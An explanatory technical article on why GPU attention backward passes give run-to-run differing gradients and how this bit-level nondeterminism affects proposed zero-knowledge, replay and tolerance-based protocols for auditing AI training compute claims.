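# Deterministic attention backward passes for verifiable neural network training

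## How attention gradients are computed on a GPU and why they vary between runs

A neural network is trained in many small steps. In each step, the network processes a batch of data (the forward pass) and a loss function scores its output. A second computation (the backward pass) then runs back through the layers to find how the loss would change if each number in the network changed slightly. These rates of change are called gradients, and the training program uses them to adjust the network's weights. Large language models are transformers, which use attention layers to let each token (a word or piece of a word) draw on other tokens. The attention backward pass uses the gradient of an attention layer's output to compute gradients for the layer's three inputs, which are its queries, keys and values.

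Most neural network training runs on graphics processors (GPUs). The fastest standard GPU programs for the attention backward pass compute slightly different gradients each time they run, even on the same machine with the same inputs. This happens because the result of floating-point addition can depend on the order in which the numbers are added, and in these programs the order of some additions depends on timing. The gradients differ in their last bits, and most people who train models ignore the differences. But they are an obstacle for anyone who wants to check a training run by repeating part of it and comparing the results bit for bit.

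### Floating-point addition depends on order

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that gives its rough size, and a fixed number of significant binary digits. Single precision, the 32-bit format, keeps 24 such digits. An exact sum often needs more, so the hardware rounds the result of each addition to the nearest number the format can hold.

*DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on faster deterministic attention, gives the example of adding 10⁸, 10⁻⁶ and −10⁸. Near 10⁸, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 8 apart, so adding 10⁻⁶ to 10⁸ gives 10⁸ again, and subtracting 10⁸ then leaves 0. Adding the two large numbers first gives exactly 0, and adding 10⁻⁶ then gives the correct sum, 10⁻⁶.

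Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). It is still commutative, because a + b and b + a have the same exact sum and round to the same number, so order can affect the result only when adding three or more numbers.

Changing the grouping usually has a much smaller effect than dropping the total to zero. In a white paper on floating-point arithmetic, NVIDIA adds three numbers close to 2, 1 and 8 in both groupings and gets totals that differ only in the final binary digits. Both totals comply with IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, so neither counts as an error.

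Adding even a few numbers in different orders can produce many different totals. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) includes a short program that adds eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The numbers are four values and their negatives, so the true total is zero, but the program produces 102 different totals.

In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) added up between 100 and a million random double-precision (64-bit) numbers, then shuffled them and added them again. With 100 numbers the two totals differed by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, and with a million by up to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Differences this small can matter, because some correctness tests in CP2K, a quantum chemistry program, allow an error of only 10⁻¹⁴. Neural network training usually uses much less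 precise number formats. One of the most common, bfloat16, keeps 8 significant binary digits, compared with 53 in double precision.

### How a GPU divides the work

A GPU consists of many processors, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), that work in parallel. The H200, a data-centre GPU, has 132 of them (Elafrou and Thomas Collignon, *Introduction to CUDA Performance Optimization*, 2024). A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU as one unit. Each kernel starts many threads in groups called thread blocks, and all the threads in a block run together on one SM. Research papers often call a thread block a cooperative thread array (CTA).

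NVIDIA's *Writing SIMT Kernels*, a chapter of the company's programming guide, sorts the GPU's memory by which threads can reach it. Four kinds matter for attention:

| Memory | Who can reach it | Size on an H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | One thread | 65,536 registers of 32 bits per SM |
| Shared memory | The threads of one thread block | Part of a 256 KiB space per SM, the rest of which serves as the L1 cache |
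| L2 cache | All SMs | 50 MB |
| Global memory | All threads | 141 GB |

A GPU's smaller memories are faster, so a kernel that keeps a running total in registers and writes it out once is faster than one that accesses global memory for every addition.

Threads in the same block can wait for one another with little overhead. Separate thread blocks have no such built-in coordination. Each starts when an SM has room for it, and they can finish in any order. An ordinary addition to a number in global memory reads the old value, adds to it and writes the result back. If two blocks add to the same number and both read it before either writes, one of the contributions is lost. An atomic addition prevents this by making the read, the addition and the write a single indivisible step. The total then includes every contribution, added in whatever order they arrive.

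Shanmugavelu and colleagues measured how this affects a plain sum. In one version of their program, each thread block summed its share of the numbers in a fixed pattern, then atomically added its subtotal to the total. They ran it 10,000 times on each of 100 arrays of a million numbers and compared the totals with those of a deterministic program. The relative differences roughly followed a bell curve. In another version, which added every number to the total atomically, they did not. The researchers could not explain why, because NVIDIA's hardware scheduling rules are proprietary. An outsider therefore cannot predict the order of the additions or safely treat the variation as ordinary random noise.

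Parallel work alone does not make results vary between runs. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices a thousand times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. Each entry of the product is a long sum that one SM computes in a fixed order, so it doesn't matter which SM finishes first. When a sum is too long for one SM, a kernel can split it into pieces and combine the subtotals in a fixed order. Methods like these let most neural network operations avoid atomic additions with almost no loss of speed. Thinking Machines names one exception common in language models, the backward pass of FlashAttention (the most widely used family of attention kernels), which is significantly slower without atomic additions.

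### The equations

An attention layer splits its work among several heads, which run the same computation separately. For one head and a sequence of N tokens, the queries Q, keys K and values V are tables with N rows and d columns, where d (the head dimension) is usually 64 or 128. The forward pass, as Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, write it, has three steps:

```
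S = α Q Kᵀ          (N × N scores, with α = 1/√d)
P = softmax(S)      (each row becomes positive weights that sum to 1)
O = P V             (the output)
```

Row i of S holds the scores of query i against every key. The softmax turns those scores into weights, and row i of the output is the weighted average of the values.

Write dX for the gradient of the loss with respect to X. The backward pass starts from dO, which arrives from the layer above, and computes:

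```
dV = Pᵀ dO
dP = dO Vᵀ
dS = P ∘ (dP − D)   (∘ multiplies entry by entry)
dQ = α dS K
dK = α dSᵀ Q
```

The third line follows from the gradient of the softmax, which for a single row is ds = (diag(p) − ppᵀ) dp. Entry j equals pⱼ times the difference between dpⱼ and the average of the row dp weighted by p. Each dpⱼ is the dot product of that row's dO with value j, so this weighted average equals the dot product of dO with the output O, which is already in memory. The kernel computes this number for each query in advance and stores it as D. It can then compute any small piece of dS without the rest of the row.

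Written out as sums, the three results look like this:

```
dVⱼ = Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ dOᵢ        (over queries i)
dKⱼ = α Σᵢ dSᵢⱼ Qᵢ      (over queries i)
dQᵢ = α Σⱼ dSᵢⱼ Kⱼ      (over keys j)
```

The gradients for keys and values sum contributions down the columns of the N × N table, while the gradient for queries sums them along the rows. Most of the difficulty with deterministic attention comes from this difference.

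### Four query tiles and four key tiles

At 16,384 tokens, the table for one head of one layer has 268 million entries and takes up 512 MiB in a 16-bit format. That is too big to keep, so FlashAttention never stores it. The kernel cuts the queries into blocks of consecutive rows, here called Q tiles, and the keys and values into KV tiles, typically with 64 or 128 rows each. It works on one pair of tiles at a time and recomputes the scores from Q and K whenever it needs them. This recomputation is one reason the backward pass takes five matrix multiplications and the forward pass only two.

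Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, assigns one thread block to each KV tile in the backward pass. Take a sequence that gives four Q tiles and four KV tiles, and follow thread block 2. It loads K₂ and V₂, sets its totals dK₂ and dV₂ to zero, and then goes through Q tiles 1 to 4 in turn. For each Q tile i it does the following:

1. Load Qᵢ, dOᵢ, the stored Dᵢ, and Lᵢ, a number per query that the forward pass saved so that the softmax needs no second pass over the row.
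2. Recompute the scores Sᵢ₂ = α QᵢK₂ᵀ and the weights Pᵢ₂ = exp(Sᵢ₂ − Lᵢ).
3. Add Pᵢ₂ᵀ dOᵢ to the running total dV₂.
4. Compute dPᵢ₂ = dOᵢ V₂ᵀ and, from it, dSᵢ₂.
5. Add α dSᵢ₂ᵀ Qᵢ to the running total dK₂.
6. Add α dSᵢ₂ K₂ to dQᵢ in global memory.

Thread block 2 keeps the totals dK₂ and dV₂ on the SM until the loop ends. No other thread block adds to them, and block 2 adds the contributions in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 on every run, so the resulting bits are the same. In step 6, however, thread blocks 1, 3 and 4 are processing the same Q tiles at the same time and also add to dQᵢ. In Dao's kernel, all four blocks use atomic additions. If block 3 adds to dQ₁ before block 2 on one run and after it on the next, the rounding can differ, and so can the last bits of dQ₁.

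If the work were divided by Q tiles, each thread block would compute one dQ tile, but every dK and dV tile would need contributions from several blocks. Because dQ is summed along the table's rows and dK and dV are summed down its columns, any single division of the table leaves at least one gradient that several SMs have to build together. Dao's choice leaves one such gradient, dQ, instead of two.

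Many recent models save memory by having several query heads share one head of keys and values. In these models, dK and dV must also be summed across the query heads that share each key and value head, and this sum must follow a fixed order for the result to be the same on every run.

How much variation is possible depends on the mask, which sets which tokens may attend to which. With a full mask, common in image models, every query attends to every key. Language models that write text from left to right use a causal mask, under which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. A causal kernel skips every pair of tiles in which all the keys come after all the queries. This removes 6 of the 16 pairs in the four-by-four case and nearly half for long sequences. In the table below, ● marks a tile pair that contributes under both masks and ○ marks one that contributes only under a full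 mask.

| | KV tile 1 | KV tile 2 | KV tile 3 | KV tile 4 | Contributions to this dQ tile (full / causal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q tile 1 | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | 4 / 1 |
| Q tile 2 | ● | ● | ○ | ○ | 4 / 2 |
| Q tile 3 | ● | ● | ● | ○ | 4 / 3 |
| Q tile 4 | ● | ● | ● | ● | 4 / 4 |

Each dQ tile starts at zero, and addition is commutative, so swapping the first two contributions doesn't change the result. A tile that receives only two contributions therefore always has the same bits. With three contributions, each number in the tile can take up to 3 different values, and with four, up to 12. Under the causal mask, the first two dQ tiles are therefore identical in every run even with atomic additions, and the possible variation grows toward the end of the sequence. In real cases a tile collects many more contributions, such as 128 under a full mask with 16,384 tokens and 128 keys per tile.

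This arithmetic may also explain some confusing user reports. In a PyTorch forum question, *Does scaled_dot_product_attention's backward support reproduce*, a user who had noticed the atomic additions in FlashAttention-2 wrote that repeated backward passes nevertheless seemed to give the same output. The post does not mention a sequence length, but with tiles of 128 keys, any sequence of up to 256 tokens has at most two contributions per dQ tile, so its outputs will match every time. Outputs for a longer sequence on an otherwise idle GPU might also match a few times by luck, so a handful of matching runs is weak evidence that a kernel is deterministic.

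### Why the forward pass normally repeats

The forward pass needs only one sum over tiles, for the output O, and that sum runs along the rows. The FlashAttention-2 kernel therefore divides the work by rows. Each thread block takes one Q tile, goes through the KV tiles in a fixed order and writes its part of O once at the end, so no two thread blocks add to the same total. Each block also keeps the largest score so far for each query and rescales its partial result when a new tile contains a larger one. Rescaling adds rounding error, but the error is the same on every run.

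The official package page, PyPI's *Flash Attention*, documents a "deterministic" option, added in version 2.4, that changes only the backward pass, with the note "The forward pass is always deterministic." Elsewhere in the model, some matrix multiplications and some communication between GPUs can also vary between runs, although Qiang and colleagues report that fixing the order of operations in the matrix multiplications usually has little effect on speed.

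### How large the differences are

Qiang and colleagues ran the same backward pass ten times on NVIDIA H800 GPUs, using the same random bfloat16 inputs each time. For each run they measured the largest difference between any entry of the gradient and the same entry in a reference result, then averaged these values over the ten runs. With atomic additions, the average was 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ under a full mask and 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ under a causal mask. In deterministic mode, where the thread blocks add to each dQ tile in a set order, the average was exactly zero under both masks.

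These are absolute differences in the worst entry, so they are a poor guide to how far a typical entry moved. Both figures are almost exactly powers of two, 2⁻¹² and 2⁻¹¹. Flipping the last bit of a bfloat16 number changes it by 2⁻¹² if the number is between about 0.03 and 0.06, and by 2⁻¹¹ if it is between about 0.06 and 0.125. The worst entry was probably off by a single last bit in both cases, though this is only an inference from the numbers. The causal figure would then be larger because early tokens average over few keys and tend to have larger gradients, whose last bit represents a larger amount. It would not mean that causal attention, which involves fewer additions, accumulates more error.

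Shanmugavelu and colleagues also define a measure of the share of entries that differ at all. A bit-for-bit comparison fails whenever that share is above zero, however small the differences are.

Differences in dQ spread to earlier layers because the backward pass runs from the last layer to the first, and each attention layer's dQ feeds into the gradient that the layer below receives. dK and dV repeat exactly when their inputs do, but in a real network those inputs differ between runs for every attention layer below the topmost one. After one update the weights differ too, and from the next step on, so does the forward pass.

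### Three kinds of reproducibility

People use "deterministic" for at least three properties, and a kernel can have one of them without the others.

Run-to-run determinism means that the same program, on the same inputs and the same hardware, gives identical bits every time. Atomic additions break this property, and FlashAttention's deterministic mode restores it. In *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL*, a guide to one of its software libraries, NVIDIA lists the conditions for its summing routine: the same input, the same launch configuration (how many threads, in what groups) and the same GPU. A new version of the software can also change the bits.

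Batch invariance means that the result for one item does not depend on how many other items the GPU processes in the same batch. Thinking Machines traced most of the inconsistency in chatbots' answers to a lack of this property. Its researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model set to always pick the most probable next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens; then 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The forward pass contained no atomic additions, so they could not have caused the differences. A server batches whatever requests arrive at the same moment, and the kernels split their sums differently for batches of different sizes. Each kernel was run-to-run deterministic, but users could not control the batch size. With kernels that add in the same order for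 every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Someone who repeats a training step can avoid this problem by using the original run's batch sizes, which is why Qiang and colleagues assume fixed batches. The problem returns if the second run divides the batch differently, for instance to fit it on fewer GPUs, because the gradient of a weight is a sum over all the tokens in the batch.

Identical results are harder to get across different GPU models. The basic operations of IEEE 754 give the same answer on any hardware that follows the standard, so a sum computed in a fully specified order would match from one GPU to another. Attention kernels don't fully specify the order, because they leave much of the adding to tensor cores, the GPU's matrix multiplication units, and different tensor-core instructions can add in different internal orders. The instructions also change between generations.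 Those on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs work on tiles 64 rows high and those on the newer Blackwell GPUs on tiles of 128, and Zadouri and colleagues point out that code written for Hopper's instructions will not run on Blackwell. NVIDIA's library has a setting that makes plain sums bit-identical across GPUs, but it takes 20 to 30 percent longer on large inputs and does not cover attention.

Calling an attention backward pass deterministic usually means only that it produces identical gradients when rerun on the same setup with the same inputs. Anyone reproducing those gradients exactly needs the same GPU model, software and batches as the original run.

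## A protocol for proving a training run, and why it needs identical bits

Some AI rules depend on how much computation went into training a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ floating-point operations for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Regulators rely on the company that trained the model to report the computation, data and procedure it used, and they have no technical way to check these reports. Rival states would have even less reason to take each other's word. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls the difficulty of making credible claims about computations the central challenge in verifying agreements to regulate AI.

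One way to check a claim about training is to rerun part of the training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, built on earlier work in which the trainer periodically saves a checkpoint of the weights and a checker reruns a few of the segments between checkpoints. The obstacles he saw included companies' reluctance to show an inspector their data and weights, and hardware noise, which would make two repetitions of the same updates "gradually diverge."

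In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang published *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, which describes a protocol that addresses both. The trainer reruns the chosen parts on its own machines and gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The protocol requires training to be deterministic down to the last bit to prevent the divergence.

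### From commitment to proof

The protocol relies on a hash function, which turns data of any size into a short string such that nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same string. To commit to a large table of numbers, the trainer hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, called the Merkle root. Publishing the root commits the trainer to every entry without revealing any of them. To reveal one entry later, the trainer supplies it together with the neighbouring hash at each level, about 30 hashes for a table of a billion entries. Anyone can then recompute the root from these and compare it with the published one.

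Before training, the trainer publishes one combined hash:

```
commitment = H( H(specification) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ root(initial weights) )
```

The specification, which stays private, describes a complete training step: the layers, number formats, optimiser, random seeds and communication between GPUs. To check the specification against real hardware, the auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the trainer runs one full step on them and proves that the step followed the specification.

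At every training step, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six tensors (tables of numbers) in each layer: the layer's input, queries, keys, values, attention output, and final output. The trainer publishes the roots in a chain where each link includes the hash of the previous one, so nobody can later reorder or replace them.

A dishonest trainer could still invent a consistent set of roots for a run that never happened, so the auditor needs evidence that the trainer does not control. Large models train on many servers, which constantly exchange activations and gradients, and the protocol places a device on the links between them to hash this traffic. In the stronger version, the device is a passive tap that the auditor owns and installs. In the weaker version, it is a programmable network card running signed firmware. The traffic is only raw evidence, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026)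 says of a related tap design, and the trainer must still connect it to the declared computation by rebuilding the messages in a replay.

The auditor randomly selects what to check. It commits to a secret random seed before training and reveals the seed only after signing the final link of the trainer's chain. The seed then determines which steps, layers and entries the trainer must prove. A trainer who knew the seed earlier could limit its cheating to places the auditor would not check.

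By this time the trainer has discarded most of the intermediate numbers, so it loads the stored weights for the chosen step and runs the step again. It passes the resulting tensors to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a proof that the program ran correctly. For each sampled entry, the program checks that the inputs and the output match the published Merkle roots, then recomputes only that entry from its inputs, with the same rounding as the GPU. If the value also travelled between servers, the program checks it against the hash from the network device. The auditor receives a proof of about 200 KB and never sees the weights or the data.

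To enforce a limit on total compute, each proof also adds the step's operation count to a running total and checks that the total is still below a maximum fixed before training.

### Why 4,605 entries

The resources needed for a zero-knowledge proof grow with the number of constraints, which are small equations that the prover must show to hold. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate about 90 constraints for one multiplication and addition. For a model the size of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, checking every entry of the matrix product that computes one layer's queries for 2,048 tokens would take about 5 × 10¹³ constraints, which is too many for current proof systems.

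With exact arithmetic, the checker could use Freivalds' algorithm, which takes much less computation. To check that C = AB, the checker multiplies both sides by a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. With floating-point numbers, computing the two sides involves additions in different orders, which round differently, so the test would reject correct results. The protocol samples individual entries instead.

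Suppose a fraction f of a tensor's entries is wrong. Each random choice misses the errors with probability 1 − f, so k independent choices all miss them with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. To keep this below a target τ, the auditor needs:

```
(1 − f)ᵏ ≤ τ
k · ln(1 − f) ≤ ln τ
k ≥ ln τ / ln(1 − f)      (dividing by a negative number flips the sign)
```

When few entries are wrong, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so k is roughly −ln τ divided by f, regardless of the tensor's size. For τ = 10⁻²⁰ and 1 percent of entries wrong, this gives 46.05 / 0.01, or 4,605 samples. The exact formula gives 4,583, so the researchers' figure is slightly more than needed. Catching errors in 0.1 percent of entries with the same confidence takes ten times as many samples.

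The tiny miss probability applies to one tensor in one step that the auditor has chosen. Recomputing attention outputs takes a lot of compute, so the researchers reduce the sample to 500 entries for them, and by the same formula the chance of missing a 1 percent deviation rises to about 0.7 percent. The auditor also checks only some steps. If 1 percent of steps are corrupt and the auditor samples 1,000, the chance of missing all the corrupt ones is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, but with the same sample size, a single corrupt step in a run of 100,000 would go undetected 99 percent of the time.

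A rounding difference in a single entry makes verification fail even if that entry is not sampled, because the trainer must also match the Merkle root, which depends on every entry. The query tensor in the example has about 34 million entries, so a sample of 4,605 would almost never include the one that changed.

### From one changed bit to a failed check

If an honest trainer's attention kernel uses atomic additions, two thread blocks may add to a dQ tile in a different order in the replay than in the original run. The dQ entry for token t and column c could then differ in its last bit.

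The layer computed its queries as Q = XW, where X is the input to this multiplication and W is the weight matrix for queries. The backward pass uses dQ to compute two further gradients:

```
dW = Xᵀ dQ       (for the weights)
dX = dQ Wᵀ       (this part passes to the layers below)
```

The changed entry contributes to every number in column c of dW, which has 16,384 numbers in Llama 3.1 405B. It also contributes to every number in row t of dX, and through dX to the gradients of the layers below. Rounding will remove the change from many of these numbers, but the tensors would stay identical only if rounding removed it from all of them.

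Next the servers exchange gradients, and the network device hashes the messages. The optimiser then updates the weights, in the simplest case by subtracting a small multiple of dW. If it stores the result in a 16-bit format, a last-bit difference in the gradient may be too small to change any weight immediately. But the formal version of the protocol also commits to the optimiser's state, which for a common optimiser such as Adam includes running averages of the gradients, usually stored in a more precise format.

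One different bit in any of these tensors gives a completely different Merkle root, and even the unchanged entries then fail to verify. To reveal an entry, the trainer must supply the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, and for an unchanged entry, one of those hashes always covers the changed entry. If the trainer rebuilds the tree from a replay with a different bit, none of the 4,605 samples will match the published root.

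The honest trainer therefore fails. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume bit-exact determinism when they argue that an honest trainer passes, and they treat a failed replay as a rejection. The auditor does not draw a new sample, because a cheater could then keep blaming bad luck until a draw was favourable. The trainer is rejected even if the difference was tiny and had no effect on the finished model.

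Even a deterministic kernel will not prevent every false alarm, because faulty hardware occasionally flips a bit. The researchers cite rates of about one such event per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, or 100 to 1,000 events in a run of ten million GPU-hours. If these fall on different steps of a 100,000-step run and each changes a committed value, a sample of 1,000 steps would include about one to ten of them. The protocol cannot yet distinguish them from cheating. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a different system for rival states and treats a failed match as a reason to investigate, because a mismatch does not reveal its cause. Investigation could work for a handful of events, but with atomic additions, nearly every replayed backward pass of a large model could differ somewhere, and investigators would have no way to tell which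 mismatches were suspicious.

### How far storage can replace determinism

A trainer could avoid some of these failures by storing more. The protocol already requires the trainer to keep the weights from every step for a limited period. Each replay then starts from the original weights, so rounding differences cannot build up from one step to the next. For Llama 3.1 405B, each copy of the weights takes about 810 GB, so 100 steps take 81 TB, which is modest for a frontier training cluster.

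The trainer can answer some challenges from stored weights. The standard forward pass of attention repeats exactly, so if the rest of the forward pass does too, the trainer can reproduce all six tensors it routinely commits, even if dQ varies between runs. The table shows when dQ matters.

| What the auditor challenges | Where the replay starts | Must dQ repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| One of the six forward tensors | Weights stored for that step | No |
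| A weight gradient, or a message between servers that contains one | Weights stored for that step | Yes, within the step |
| The weights after the update | Weights and optimiser state stored for that step | Yes, within the step |
| Any tensor | A checkpoint from some steps earlier | Yes, in every step since the checkpoint |

The last row applies if the auditor wants to sample the whole run after it ends. Keeping every copy of the weights for 100,000 steps would take 81,000 TB. The figure of 810 GB per copy excludes the optimiser's state, and Adam's two running averages would add another 3.2 TB per step if each takes 32 bits per parameter. Keeping occasional checkpoints and replaying from the nearest one would take less storage, but it works only if every step in between repeats exactly. Auditing in short windows avoids storing the whole run, because the trainer deletes each window's data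 once its proofs are complete. The auditor uses a separate seed for each window.

Whether the middle rows apply depends on what the trainer commits, which the paper describes in three different ways. Its list of what the trainer routinely commits, which it also uses to estimate hashing overhead, contains only forward tensors. The overview diagram adds a root for the gradients on each server. In a worked example with a tiny two-layer network without attention, the trainer publishes roots for the gradients and for the next weights. None of the three includes dQ, so any difference in dQ would show up only in numbers computed from it.

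Leaving out the gradients would make the protocol easier for an honest trainer, but the auditor would learn much less. The auditor can use forward tensors to confirm that the declared weights processed the declared data, but not that the next weights came from the declared update. A trainer could substitute weights from a different, secret run. To rule that out, the auditor has to check the backward pass, including attention. Gradients sent between servers also appear in the network record, whether or not the trainer publishes roots for them.

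Enforcing a compute limit alone requires less checking. A trainer can exceed the limit with a larger model, more data or more steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that a wider model has weight matrices of the wrong shape, a deeper one produces too much network traffic, and extra steps show up as extra rounds of communication. If the trainer uses ten times the declared data, 90 percent of its steps contain examples outside the committed dataset, so checking the inputs of two random steps has a 99 percent chance of finding such a step. None of these checks compares a replayed dQ with the original. The researchers still use denser sampling by default, partly because they have not ruled out ways around the simpler checks. Verifying claims about the training procedure requires the denser sampling anyway.

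The trainer could also store the intermediate tensors instead of replaying anything. The six forward tensors take up about 275 MB per layer for one microbatch of 2,048 tokens, or 35 GB across the model's 126 layers. A training step contains many microbatches, so a step with a million tokens would produce 17 TB, not counting gradients.

Storing only dQ would take less space. If everything else in the step is deterministic, a replay could load the original dQ at each layer and reproduce the rest. A dQ tensor is as large as Q, so it would take 8.5 GB per microbatch, or about 4 TB for a step of one million tokens. A window of 100 such steps would need roughly 410 TB, five times the space for the weights. That might be possible for short windows, although the GPUs would have to write all of it out during training. The auditor would also need proof that the stored numbers are correct.

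### The checker has to know the order

Suppose the trainer has kept the original dQ and the auditor samples one entry, which the program inside the virtual machine must then recompute. With 2,048 tokens and 128 keys per tile, the entry is a sum of up to 16 terms, one from each KV tile. There are 16!/2, or about ten trillion, ways to add 16 terms one after another, since swapping the first two makes no difference. Many of these orders will round to the same total, but the program must use one that reproduces the stored value, and a kernel with ordinary atomic additions doesn't record the order it used.

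The specification therefore has a field for the accumulation order, alongside the GPU model and the version of the attention kernel. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write, "The committed order is what the proof checker verifies." Run-to-run determinism is not enough. If a kernel always adds in the same order but nobody outside the manufacturer knows that order, the replay will match the published roots, but the program can't recompute a sampled entry.

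The order of additions inside the GPU's matrix multiplication units matters too. The simplest form of the check adds one product at a time to a 32-bit running total, but real GPUs group their additions in ways that vary by GPU model, and at present each GPU model would need its own hand-built version of the check. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that, for at least some workloads, ordinary software can simulate a GPU running a trained model and predict and reproduce its rounding. Doing the same inside a zero-knowledge proof is, in Cankaya's words, "an open, intricate problem".

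Cankaya's own system would normally use no such proofs. Instead, each party would rerun the sampled work on machines it trusts, in a sealed facility inside the data centre, and a result would come out only if the machines agreed. The operator must still avoid additions whose order depends on timing, and must record what a checker needs to reproduce the rest. The need for a known order comes from exact recomputation, so a better proof system would not remove it.

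### What is missing and what is estimated

The protocol covers the initial training of dense models, in which every weight takes part in processing every token. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the model. These are large gaps, since many leading models are mixtures of experts and companies increasingly rely on reinforcement learning. The network device also cannot observe traffic between GPUs in the same server.

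Nobody has built the whole system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems, and they consider the proof of the backward pass the riskiest. No one had demonstrated such a proof for a full language model in the GPU's own number formats, and their first goal is to do so for a transformer with one million parameters. If that is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. Most existing zero-knowledge proofs of training first convert the model to exact arithmetic, in which the order of addition doesn't affect the result. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a survey from November, describes fine-tuning with small adapters as the natural place to start, because most of the model stays fixed.

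The standard library for communication between NVIDIA GPUs also has no stable public message format, so there is no agreed way to tell which bytes in the network record belong to which tensor. Cankaya adds that training links carry so much data that taps would probably have to record only a sample.

Most of the cost figures are calculations. The researchers estimate that proving one full training step would require about 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints and take 1,024 GPUs around seven hours, at a cost of about $14,000. They assume 90 constraints per multiplication and addition, but the real number could be between 50 and 150. They also assume a proving speed that they say may be optimistic. Proving a mix of many small challenges and ten full steps would cost about $326,000, or 0.33 percent of a $100 million training budget. Hashing the six forward tensors would add an estimated 0.5 to 1.5 percent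 to the cost of training. The researchers estimate that a first deployable version is about 36 months away.

The overhead of determinism is one of the few figures they measured, though on a much smaller model. It is also the largest item in their budget of the trainer's overhead, and most of it comes from the attention backward pass.

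## Checking training without a deterministic kernel

An auditor may not need the attention backward pass to be deterministic. It could accept gradients that are close enough to the originals, or the trainer could record enough about its rounding for someone else to reproduce it. Researchers have built several systems that use these approaches, mostly for clients who pay another company to train or fine-tune a model and want to check that the company did the work.

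### Accepting small differences

The simplest approach is to rerun part of the training and accept the original result if it is within a set tolerance of the rerun. The tolerance has to be wide enough to allow rounding differences between honest runs, but too narrow to let cheating pass.

One option is to set the tolerance at the largest error that floating-point rounding could cause. *TAO* (2025), a paper on tolerance-based checks of neural networks, found that measured errors in transformers were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than these worst-case bounds. Attackers who exploited the gap succeeded in up to 2.4 percent of attempts on the language model Qwen3-8B. No attack succeeded against tolerances based on measured errors.

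In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) use measured errors to check fine-tuning. Before the job starts, they train honestly for a few steps and replay those steps on ten GPU models, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. They record percentiles of the gradient differences, because a single overall figure could hide a large change to a few entries, and set the limits at three times these values. After the job, a committee replays randomly chosen intervals from stored checkpoints. For each interval, it computes gradients on the same batch at the weights it reached and at the weights the trainer committed to, and rejects the interval if the gradients differ by more than the limits.

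The committee caught every shortcut the researchers tried, such as dropping data or training in lower precision. An attacker who knew the limits and kept its changes within them never changed the model's behaviour as intended. Even before being tripled, the limits rejected at most 0.43 percent of honest steps, although tripled limits from one dataset rejected 1.1 percent of honest intervals on another. The checks added 14.3 percent to the computation of unverified training, excluding calibration.

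That is good evidence against the attacks in the experiments, but not a proof. Su and colleagues aim to catch only deviations that push gradients past the limits, and they exclude attacks on the optimiser's state. A bias small enough to pass every check could still add up. Ordinary rounding errors point in roughly random directions, so their sum over n steps grows roughly as √n, while the sum of a deliberate bias in one direction grows as n. Over 10,000 steps, errors of size e would add up to about 100e if they were random and 10,000e if they all pointed one way. This estimate ignores how training amplifies or dampens changes. The auditor never sees the total, because each replay starts from the weights the trainer committed, which already contain any earlier bias.

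Differences between honest runs also grow during a replay. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of GPU and found that the weights moved steadily further apart. Su and colleagues can keep a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step, which cuts storage by a factor of 1,996, but longer replays may need a wider tolerance.

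Their client has to trust that most of the committee is honest, and the committee has to see the weights and the data. A tolerance is also hard to use in a protocol built on Merkle roots, because the roots match only if every bit does, so the trainer would have to store the original gradients.

### Logging how numbers were rounded

Srivastava and colleagues try to remove the differences by having the trainer compute each layer's output in 64-bit arithmetic and then round it to 32 bits, in both the forward and the backward pass. Changing the order of additions usually affects only the last few of the 64-bit result's 53 significant binary digits, so rounding to 24 digits removes most of the differences.

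Rounding to a shorter number format doesn't remove all the differences between the trainer's and the auditor's results. Suppose the system rounds to whole numbers, and the trainer's GPU computes 2.4999 where the auditor's computes 2.5001. The trainer rounds to 2 and the auditor to 3. To prevent this, the trainer logs that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too. But the auditor can't copy every decision. If the trainer has 3.0001 and the auditor 2.9999, both should round to 3, but an auditor who copied "down" would get 2. The trainer therefore logs "ignore" for numbers close to a value that the shorter format can hold. Each log entry is "up", "down" or "ignore", so five entries fit in one byte (3⁵ = 243).

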